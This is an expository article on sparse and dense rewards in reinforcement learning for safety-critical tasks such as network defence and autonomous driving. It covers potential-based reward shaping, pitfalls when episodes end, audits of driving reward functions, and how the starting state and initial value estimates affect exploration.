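# Sparse and dense rewards in reinforcement learning for safety-critical tasks

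## What sparse and dense rewards are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number computed after every action by a formula the designer chooses. A reward is sparse if it changes only when the program reaches its goal or fails to reach it, and dense if it responds to many things along the way. The choice between sparse and dense rewards affects how fast the program learns and what behaviour it learns. Both matter more in tasks such as driving, medical treatment or the defence of a computer network, where a mistake can do lasting harm.

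### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes that rule so that the agent receives more reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which runs for a number of steps from a starting state before the environment resets. The starting-state distribution describes how often episodes begin in each state.

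The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Designers often let later rewards count for less, which they call discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of its original value. Because the return is a sum of rewards over time, an action that brings a low reward now can still be the right one if it leads to states with high rewards.

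An agent that always took the action that had worked best so far might never find a better one, so it also has to explore, often by acting partly at random. Two algorithms come up repeatedly in the experiments on reward design. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy directly, in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network to make the estimates. With either algorithm, the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another if everything it has tried so far led to the same return.

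### One task, five rewards

In one task from *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), an agent learns to defend ten computers in a network simulator called Yawning Titan. An episode lasts 100 steps. At each step the attacker has a 90% chance of launching an attack, and its attacks never fail. The agent can scan the network, restore a computer or, in some versions, place a decoy. Its goal is to keep the number of compromised computers, those under the attacker's control, as low as possible.

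The table gives the rewards that Bates and colleagues compared, with the amount each pays in three situations.

| Reward | What the agent receives at each step | 0 compromised | 3 compromised | 10 compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no computer is compromised, otherwise 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all ten are compromised, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none, −1 if all ten, otherwise 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
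| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised computer | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised computer; also −0.5 for restoring, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | −0.5 | −3.5 | −10.5 |

(The last row assumes that the defender has just restored a computer.)

A sparse reward changes value only at a goal or failure condition, while a dense reward differs between most states or actions. If a defender cuts the number of compromised computers from seven to three, its dense negative reward rises from −7 to −3, but none of the sparse rewards change.

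The complex reward also penalizes actions. Restoring two computers carries the same penalty as leaving one compromised for a step, a trade-off the reward's designer had to choose. Bates and colleagues modelled the formula on the rewards that come with popular network simulators. Yawning Titan's own reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a computer and 8 for adding a deceptive one, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values.

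Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour thought to lead to the goal, on top of the reward for the goal itself. Suppose the designer keeps the sparse positive reward and adds 0.3 whenever the defender restores a compromised computer. A defender that lets the attacker in and cleans up within the same step now earns 1.3, while one that keeps the attacker out earns 1. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, adds rewards without changing which policy is best. In tasks with a physical target, the usual addition is a reward for getting closer. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes the drawback that a distance term can create artificial local optima. For instance, a robot arm might settle just behind an obstacle because every way round it leads further from the target at first.

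### Three properties that studies often vary together

Sparse and dense rewards can differ in three ways: how often they arrive, how many terms they have, and whether the best policy under the reward is also best by the designer's real objective. A reward that meets this last condition is goal-aligned.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions (moves from one state to another) that give more than the base reward, which is the amount most transitions give. A task has sparse rewards if this share is above zero but far below one. The definition sets no exact threshold, and it fits some cases badly. Under the sparse negative reward, no transition gives more than the base reward of 0, so the density is zero and the reward does not count as sparse, although nearly everyone would call it sparse.

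The definition also counts transitions rather than how often an agent receives the reward during an episode. Ten computers, each compromised or not, allow 1,024 combinations, and the agent receives the sparse positive reward in only one, so the reward is very sparse across states. Yet a good defender spends most of its time in that state. When the attacker moved first in each step, the agents that Bates and colleagues trained on this reward received it on all 100 steps of the episode. They call the reward "sparse in action-state space" but say the agent can still encounter it frequently. By contrast, a defender stops receiving the sparse negative reward as it improves.

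A reward can be nonzero at every step and still be sparse. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that give a reward only when the agent reaches a goal from tasks that give the same reward at every step, and treats both as sparse. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, used the constant version for robot arms, giving −1 at every step until the arm reached its target and the episode ended. Because the reward never varies, the agent can learn only from some episodes ending sooner and so accumulating a smaller penalty.

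Density is also a poor guide to difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze-like task with 101 transitions, 3 of which led to the goal and were rewarded. They then removed up to four unrewarded transitions, one at a time, which raised the density from 2.97% to 3.09%. An agent moving at random reached the goal less often as a result. Because they designed the task to make this point and the change in density is tiny, the result shows only that density alone doesn't determine difficulty. In a second experiment, which is more relevant to reward design, agents had to get past laser beams to reach an exit, and the researchers rewarded each crossing either immediately or up to four steps late. The density stayed the same, but agents learned better the sooner the reward came.

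A dense reward need not have more terms than a sparse one. The dense negative reward and the sparse positive reward each have a single term. The complex reward adds several more, each with a weight relative to the others that may be wrong.

Whether a reward is aligned with the goal is a separate question from whether it is sparse or dense. Under the sparse negative reward, a defender can lose nine computers out of ten and still get a perfect return of 0, as long as it keeps the last one. Something similar happened in one experimental configuration, where agents trained on this reward earned a mean return of 0.0 while the attacker held about nine computers, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 computers. The dense negative reward follows the stated goal closely because it counts what the defender wants to minimise.

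A study that compares the sparse positive reward with the complex dense one therefore changes the reward's density, its number of terms, and perhaps its alignment all at once. If the sparse reward performs better, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible. Including the plain dense negative reward helps, because it differs from the complex one only in having no penalties for actions.

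### Reach tasks and stay tasks

There are also different types of task. In a reach task, the agent starts away from the goal and must get there. In a stay task, the agent starts in an acceptable state and must remain in it or return to it.

The standard illustration is a pole hinged to a cart. The agent pushes the cart left and right to keep the pole upright. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) includes two tasks with the same cart, pole and physics. In "balance" the pole starts near upright, and in "swing-up" it starts pointing down. Each task has a smooth reward and a sparse one. Under the sparse reward, the balancing agent collects reward from the first moment, while the swing-up agent collects none until it has swung the pole up.

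The best-known version of the balancing task is in Gymnasium, a library of test environments. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the pole starts within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of vertical, the agent receives +1 for every step, and the episode ends if the pole tilts past 12 degrees, if the cart runs too far to either side, or after 500 steps. The return is the number of steps survived. Gymnasium also has a setting that gives 0 on every step and −1 at failure. Both rewards are constant until failure and both favour keeping the pole up, but the failure penalty only separates early falls from late ones if it is discounted. Without discounting, a fall at step 10 and a fall at step 200 both give a return of −1. With γ = 0.99, the early fall gives −0.91 and the late one −0.14, so the agent does better by delaying the fall.

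Defending a network that starts with no compromised computers is a stay task. Many practical tasks combine reaching and staying, since a robot that reaches its target usually has to stop there. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent trained only to minimise the time of its first arrival has no incentive to slow down or remain, and proposes counting an arrival only when the agent matches the goal for several consecutive steps. Vasan and colleagues dealt with the same problem by ending the episode only if the arm reached the target at nearly zero speed. Control engineers go further and treat staying as a separate requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) concerns systems that must reach a set of target states, avoid obstacles on the way and then remain in the set despite disturbances. The system may be unable to remain in the set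 from some states inside it, as when a car enters a parking bay too fast to stop there, and methods built only for reaching cannot identify these states.

### What makes a task safety-critical

In a safety-critical task, some failures are rare but severe, which changes how an agent can learn and how researchers should judge it.

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must avoid pedestrians. Because the consequences of a bad state are irreversible, the agent often cannot explore in the real world and has to learn from recorded data. Network-defence researchers use simulators instead, since a simulated attacker can overrun a simulated network thousands of times and use only computing time. What the agent learns is then limited by how accurate the simulator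 is.

Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. If one defender lets the attacker hold half a computer on average in 95% of episodes and all ten in the other 5%, while a second always loses exactly one, the first has the better average, 0.975 against 1, but few network owners would choose it. A common formal remedy is to maximise the reward while capping the average harm from failures. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) objects that such a cap can still permit rare catastrophic failures in individual episodes. Bates and colleagues therefore report both the overall average and the average over the worst 5% of test episodes, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. On that measure, the first defender scores 10 and the second scores 1.

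### Why comparisons need an independent score

Agents trained on different rewards earn returns in different units, so their returns can't be compared directly. A return of 60 under the sparse positive reward and one of −400 under the dense negative reward could describe the same defender. Scoring every agent by one of the competing rewards gives an advantage to agents trained on that reward, and the ranking can depend on which reward is chosen. For example, if defender A keeps the network clean for 60 steps and loses all ten computers for the other 40, while defender B has one compromised computer throughout, A scores higher under the sparse positive reward (60 to 0), but B scores higher under the dense negative reward (−100 to −400).

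The solution is to measure something that none of the agents received as a reward. Vasan and colleagues counted how many steps the arm took to reach its target and how long it then stayed there. Bates and colleagues used what they call a ground truth score, which is the larger of the number of computers compromised during a step and the number compromised at its end. They included the count during the step because an attacker can seize a computer and lose it again before the simulator computes the reward. If the attacker briefly holds three computers during a step and two at the end, the score is 3. Agents could earn the sparse positive reward on all 100 steps and still average 0.9 compromised computers because the attacker took one computer in nine steps out of ten and the defender restored it before each step ended. No defender can do better than this when the attacker moves first.

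The choice of score can change which reward function ranks best. Bates and colleagues also trained agents in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 machines whose standard reward is dense and complex. When scored by the mean standard reward per step, the agents trained on that reward came first (−0.99), just ahead of the sparse positive-negative agents (−1.01) and well ahead of the sparse positive agents (−1.37). The order reverses on the ground truth score, where lower is better, though the gaps are small: 1.29 for sparse positive, 1.35 for sparse positive-negative and 1.41 for the standard reward. The agents trained on the standard reward also fall from first to last when the median of that reward is used instead of the mean.

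Someone still has to choose what an independent score measures. If it counts compromised machines, an office laptop matters as much as the server that runs the plant, so an owner who cares mainly about the server would want a different score.

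## How added rewards change what an agent learns to do

A reward added to speed up learning can also change which policy is best. In a 1998 simulation, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it an extra reward that seemed reasonable. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the extra reward over and over.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal worth 10, and the designer adds +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal earns about 9.6 from the added rewards and 9.1 from the goal itself, or 18.7 in all. An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects +1 on every second step:

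1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn more than twice the return of one that does. The policy with the highest return is slightly worse still for the designer. The agent walks nine steps, then moves back and forth just short of the goal, for a return of about 54. The designer could raise the reward for reaching the goal, but it would have to be more than about 49 for finishing to give a higher return than looping, or about 499 if the discount factor were 0.999.

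### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state generally pays, and moving back costs. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted rewards F over three steps:

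[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. This is a telescoping sum, and for an episode of N steps it gives

new return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is fixed before the agent acts, so it is the same for every policy. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. The added rewards then change every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

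In the example, the designer could set Φ to minus the number of steps left to the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and the step back loses 0.90. The looping agent gains a little on each round, and over an endless loop these gains add up to 10. The direct route also earns 10 from F, so the added reward gives looping no advantage. The looping agent's return is 10 and the direct agent's is 19.1, a gap of 9.1, which is the same as with the goal reward alone.

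Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer assumes more about the task. Any other added reward that depends on the agent's moves changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer has to show this from the details of that task.

The guarantee holds only if the γ in F is the same as the one in the return. The original theorem also required Φ to depend only on the state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) recounts how researchers have since relaxed this second condition. For instance, Φ can also change over time. If Φ depends on the agent's action, the agent must add the potential back to its estimates when choosing an action, or the guarantee fails.

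### What happens when an episode ends

The condition that matters most in practice is how episodes end. According to Forbes and colleagues, the original proof covers only tasks that run forever or have a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Most training episodes stop at one of several final states or at a time limit, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent ends up, and therefore on its actions.

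Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two final states. The first is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the second is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0. With shaping and a discount factor γ of 0.99, entering the worthless state gives a reward of 990 and entering the valuable one gives 109.9. The agent therefore maximizes its reward by choosing the worthless state, as it would for any γ above 10/99.

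Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this and makes the two endings worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this doesn't work because a difference in potential between the states just before the end can mislead the agent in the same way. The rule also applies to time limits. If an episode stops after 250 steps in the middle of a corridor, that spot counts as a final state and has zero potential for that episode, but it keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in another episode.

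Setting the last potential to zero makes the final step cancel the added reward the agent gained on the way. Forbes and colleagues used a similar correction for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for finding states that are new or hard to predict. Such bonuses are popular where the main reward is sparse, but they can fail badly. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent rewarded for seeing things it could not predict became fixated on a screen of flashing random images. Their method leaves the bonus in place until the last step of the episode, then corrects for it. In two small test environments, it kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

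### Constant rewards and early endings

Adding the same number c to every reward looks harmless. If every episode lasts N steps, it is, because each policy's return changes by the same amount:

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹)

If the agent's actions affect the episode length N, the total added by a constant per-step reward differs between policies. Suppose a simulated car receives −1 at every step until it arrives or crashes, with no discounting. A car that crashes at step 5 gets a return of −5, while one that arrives safely at step 100 gets −100, so crashing earns the higher return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, crashing still earns more, at −4.9 compared with −63.4.

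A large enough penalty for crashing solves the problem. Without discounting, it has to exceed 95 in this example and 295 on a route that takes 300 steps. A penalty tuned on short routes may therefore leave crashing as the best choice on long ones. The designer can also keep the episode running after a crash, with the wrecked car still receiving −1 per step until a fixed time limit, so that crashing doesn't avoid any of the per-step penalties.

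The direction of the bias depends on the sign of the constant and on what ends the episode.

| Constant added at each step | If failure ends the episode | If reaching the goal ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Failing sooner costs less | Arriving sooner costs less |
| Positive | Surviving longer earns more | Arriving later earns more |

The balancing task Cart Pole gives a constant positive reward at each step, which suits it because only failure can end an episode before the time limit. If 2 were subtracted from every reward, the best policy would be to drop the pole as fast as possible. A driving task usually ends on either a crash or an arrival, so adding a negative constant to each step's reward makes crashing more attractive, while adding a positive one encourages the agent to delay arriving. In the Yawning Titan network task, an episode always lasts 100 steps, so adding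 a constant to every reward can't change the best policy, though it may still affect how the agent learns.

Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with the theorem. A constant shift c is equivalent to a constant potential of c / (γ − 1), except at the end of an episode. With c = −1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is 100 in every state. The final potential must be zero to keep the best policy unchanged, so the penalty on the last step must be 100 instead of 1. This is the discounted total of a penalty of 1 per step forever. A constant penalty therefore leaves the best policy unchanged if an agent that crashes still receives the penalties for all the steps it skipped.

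### Shaping as a head start

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning and related methods, it is equivalent to changing the return estimates the agent starts with before it has any experience, Q(s, a) for action a in state s. The paper compares two agents. One starts from ordinary estimates and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s).

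After each step, Q-learning corrects its estimate in proportion to an error, the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just found. For the agent with shaping, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the ordinary reward and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. For the other agent it is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it can be taken out of the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Given the same experiences, the agents therefore always make the same corrections. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so the agents also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules.

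Potential-based shaping therefore works as a set of first guesses about which states are good. Experience eventually overrides these guesses, which also explains why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. But bad guesses can make learning very slow. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. If the estimates are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and the agent moves on to untried ones.

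A penalty of −1 per step is dangerous when a crash ends the episode, but it is popular in goal-reaching tasks because it encourages exploration. Value estimates that start at zero are too optimistic when every true value is negative, so the agent explores systematically. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found that, on a row of 60 states with the goal at the far end, Q-learning learned the right behaviour faster with a penalty for each step than with a single reward at the goal.

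How well the potentials fit the agent's initial estimates can matter more than how good the potentials are. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. With initial estimates of −1 or +1, the agent failed to learn the route within 100,000 steps. With initial estimates of 0, it learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle.

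Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole experiment is more worrying for safety. They based the potential on how upright the pole was and then shifted it by various constants, keeping the final potential at zero so that the theorem still applied. Some shifts made agents learn faster than they did without shaping, but with shifts that raised the reward for ordinary steps, agents barely kept the pole up at all. This may be because those shifts also add a large reward when the pole falls. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to the reward for each ordinary step requires a potential of around −100 in every non-final state, which adds about 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. An agent that keeps balancing receives the equivalent spread over hundreds of steps, so in theory it loses nothing, but an untrained agent encounters the large reward for falling first. The theorem guarantees only that shaping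 leaves the best policy unchanged, and agents in training can be far from that policy for a long time.

In a grid task with a reward of −1 per step, the shift that best matched the initial value estimates made every ending attractive, including the time limit. Some runs learned the route almost at once, but others got stuck moving in and out of the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

### Choosing potentials when the state is partly hidden

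A good potential reflects how promising a state is, but in many safety-critical tasks nobody can observe the whole state. For example, a network defender doesn't know which computers the attacker controls until it scans them.

In a simulator, the designer can compute Φ from the true state, including what the agent can't see. The sum still telescopes. But two situations that look identical to the agent may then give different rewards, which it can't explain from its observations. This method also needs a simulator, because the true count isn't available in a real network.

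The alternative is to compute Φ from what the agent has observed. This is also legitimate, as Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to potentials that depend on any variables, including the history of the episode, provided that the agent's choices cannot affect what remains of the added rewards at the end. But it can make learning harder. Suppose Φ is minus the number of computers known to be compromised. A scan that uncovers three hidden compromises lowers Φ from 0 to −3, so the defender immediately loses about 3 points, whereas it loses nothing by not scanning. Later rewards for cleaning up the computers offset the loss, but until the defender has learned this, scanning will seem worse than not scanning.

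Wiewiora's equivalence also fails when an agent can't tell apart two states with different potentials, because the agent has one estimate for both and can't start it at two values. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might be especially useful to such agents, because the reward can carry information that their observations lack, but left the analysis to others.

### The argument that dense rewards bias behaviour

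Few designers of dense rewards use potentials. They usually add up weighted terms for things that tend to go with success, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The weights determine how much of one term makes up for a loss in another. If the agent can raise the total by doing worse on the goal and better on another term, the best policy will do so, even if the designer would not have accepted the result. This can't happen when the agent is rewarded only for the goal, because there are no other terms to increase.

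How often a dense reward goes wrong depends on how carefully the designer chose it. Sowerby and colleagues tested roughly the least careful choice by drawing about 10 million rewards at random for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, with a separate value for each square. Only about 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the intended route the best policy. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is not an error rate for real rewards, but it shows how few of the possible rewards work even in a very simple task.

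Dense rewards that pass this test can still slow learning. On the 60-state row, Sowerby and colleagues made every third state a subgoal with a slightly better reward than its neighbours. The best policy was still to head for the goal, but the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made learning faster. They also tried two rewards with a different value in every state. One did much worse than the other because it made the best action in each state barely better than the next best.

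There are two good replies to the argument. First, some of the extra terms may be part of the goal. If restoring a computer interrupts someone's work, a penalty for restoring it reflects real harm, and leaving it out would bias the agent towards needless disruption. Whether a term is shaping or part of the objective can therefore depend on the organisation. Second, the argument concerns the best policy, which training often fails to reach. An agent may well end up safer with a slightly biased reward that it can learn from than with a perfect reward that it never encounters. Neither reply helps a designer who added a term only as a hint and then trained the agent long enough for it to learn to exploit that term.

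### An audit of driving rewards

Driving research gives an idea of how common these problems are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, selected from leading journals and conferences. They developed eight checks that a person can apply to a reward function without training an agent.

| Check | What to look for |
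|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, added to those for outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Mismatched preferences | Two trips that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
| Undesired risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but at which driving still scores as well as staying parked |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
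| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits |
| Redundant attributes | Several terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer adjusted after watching agents trained on it |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end an episode |

The last check matters because, without the discount factor and the conditions that end an episode, a reader can't work out whether the agent gets a higher return by crashing than by continuing.

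Designers can check how much risk a reward function allows by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 500 and staying parked earns 0. The break-even rate is then one crash in six trips, because five completed trips earn 500 points and the crash loses them. An agent that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving. Lowering the break-even rate to one crash in a million trips would require a penalty of about 100 million points.

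Thirteen of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed used reward shaping. The added terms encouraged agents, for example, to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake other vehicles, keep away from them, or steer straight. These habits are usually reasonable, but a driver who has to swerve round a cyclist should leave the centre of the lane. Whether the agent does so depends on how the reward terms are weighted. Across all eight checks, Knox and colleagues found flaws in nearly every reward.

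One example is a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalises lack of progress at every step, the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision, so the car earns more reward by driving into the obstacle. This is the same early-crash problem, in a reward that people had proposed for real research.

The audit examined reward formulas, so a flaw it found shows only what an agent would do if it learned to exploit that flaw. An agent may never discover that crashing can increase its reward, particularly if training is short or the road is seldom blocked. A formula with no flaws doesn't guarantee good driving either, since the agent may fail to learn. The count of 13 can't show that shaping made any of the cars drive worse, because Knox and colleagues did not train matched agents on sparse and shaped versions of the same reward. The 19 publications came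 from leading venues and aren't a random sample of the field, although one might expect work that passed demanding peer review to have better rewards than average.

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a gentle bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Progress terms often reward speed or distance travelled, and some do so even if the car is heading away from its destination. Two publications penalised hard braking to improve comfort, although a car may need to brake hard to avoid a crash.

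Most of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed added the reward terms together. Weights let a designer put safety first, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that there is little guidance on how to set them and that the right balance may change from a motorway to a city street. An alternative is to rank the objectives strictly, so that comfort counts only when choosing among equally safe actions. This removes the need for weights, but the version they discuss needs a threshold for each objective, which also has to be tuned by hand.

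For safety, they recommend a sparse penalty for collisions, graded by severity, but they also keep a dense term for risk, such as the time left before a collision at current speeds. They found no general method for validating a reward except the eight checks, and consider some of these impractical to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

No later audit appears to have repeated the checks on newer work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers research in the driving simulator CARLA, still lists sparse or poorly shaped rewards as a widespread limitation. It also describes a problem in some systems that combine reinforcement learning with imitation of a demonstrator. These systems give a manoeuvre a high reward when the demonstrator performs it but a low one when the agent finds it by exploring, which can make the demonstrator's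 actions look better than they are. The review notes that researchers usually test only a few handmade rewards, so direct comparisons such as the CaRL driving experiment are needed to find out how much the choice of reward affects driving.

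## Why the starting state decides whether a sparse reward is found

An agent can learn from a sparse reward only after encountering it, so a reward that describes the goal perfectly can still be useless for training. How soon the agent encounters the reward depends largely on how many correct actions it must take from the episode's starting state before the reward changes.

### A chain of ten choices

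Suppose an agent has to make ten correct choices in a row to reach a goal. Each choice has two options, a wrong one sends the agent back to the start, and only the goal gives a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds, on average, in one attempt out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the average attempt lasts just under two steps, and the agent needs 2,046 steps on average to reach its first reward.

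A simulator can run 2,046 steps quickly, but each further choice doubles the number of steps needed to find the reward. A chain of twenty choices takes about 2.1 million steps, and a chain of thirty takes about 2.1 billion. The agent doesn't improve during this search because every failed attempt has the same return of 0.

If the agent instead starts one step from the goal, half of its attempts succeed. Once it has learned the last choice, the designer can move the start back one step, and the agent again has only one unknown choice to make. Assume that one success is enough to learn a choice and that a mistake returns the agent to its current starting point. A stage that begins k steps from the goal then takes k + 1 steps on average, because the agent fails once on average, which takes one step, and then succeeds in k steps. All ten stages take 65 steps instead of 2,046, and with twenty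 choices the total is 230 steps instead of 2.1 million.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, tested this on the same kind of chain with a real learning algorithm, which needs more than one success to learn a choice. They counted the steps the agent took to learn the whole chain, in 20 runs at each chain length. The number of steps grew exponentially with the chain's length when every episode began at the start of the chain, but only with the square of the length when the starting state moved back from the goal.

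Spreading the starts evenly along the chain lets about one attempt in ten succeed, but half of the successes start in the state next to the goal and only 3% start in the farther half of the chain. The agent therefore gets most of its feedback about the choices that were easiest to learn anyway, which limits the benefit of spreading the starts.

Real tasks rarely have exactly one correct action at each step, so a formula like this can't give their difficulty. A designer can instead measure it by running the untrained policy and counting how often it reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues found this count to be a good early predictor of success on robot tasks.

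### What a penalty for each step changes

The chain calculation assumes that the agent explores at random. Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge often takes exponential time to reach a goal, even when every action has a predictable effect. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the rewards or to the initial value estimates lets the agent avoid both random exploration and the exponential time.

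Sowerby and colleagues restate the result for an agent whose estimates all start at zero. If the agent receives +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, the time is at most proportional to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Doubling the number of states quadruples that bound, whereas going from ten choices to twenty multiplies the random agent's wait by about a thousand.

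If the agent is rewarded only at the goal and its value estimates start at zero, Q-learning has no error to correct until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent keeps choosing at random. A penalty of −1 per step makes the same starting estimates optimistic, which pushes the agent towards actions it hasn't tried.

In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat identify r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the ordinary reward r forever, as the threshold that determines how an agent explores. The agent explores systematically if its initial value estimates are above the threshold, behaves randomly if they are equal to it, and keeps going back to states it has already visited if they are below it. Under a goal-only reward the threshold is 0, so an agent whose estimates start at zero behaves randomly. Under a penalty of −1 per step with γ = 0.99 the threshold is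 −100, so an agent with the same estimates explores systematically.

A designer can get the same effect without changing the reward. Matignon and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a pendulum, with a reward of 1 whenever the pendulum was within 45 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise. The agent had great difficulty learning the task when its estimates started at 0, but did better when they started at 0.1.

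The agent's initial estimates also explain some of the benefit of reward shaping. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses an agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random. When its estimates start at zero, the agent needs exponentially many episodes under a goal-based reward but only polynomially many under a shaped version of it. The paper attributes the difference to optimism, because zero is a low estimate under the original reward and a high one under the shaped reward. This fits Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial estimates.

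Koenig and Simmons show in *Exploration with and without a Map* that even an optimistic agent with a step penalty may need on the order of n³ steps to find the goal among n states, if each state can have up to n actions. No method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst case. In some environments, however, an agent that builds a map as it goes needs only about n² steps, while plain Q-learning needs n³.

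These proofs also assume that actions have fixed effects, that the agent stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The assumption that every state stays reachable fails if a mistake does permanent damage, unless a simulator resets the environment. The assumption of separate estimates fails for neural networks, which generalise between similar states. When a network lowers its estimate for one corridor, it may also lower the optimistic estimate that would have led the agent to explore a similar corridor it has never entered.

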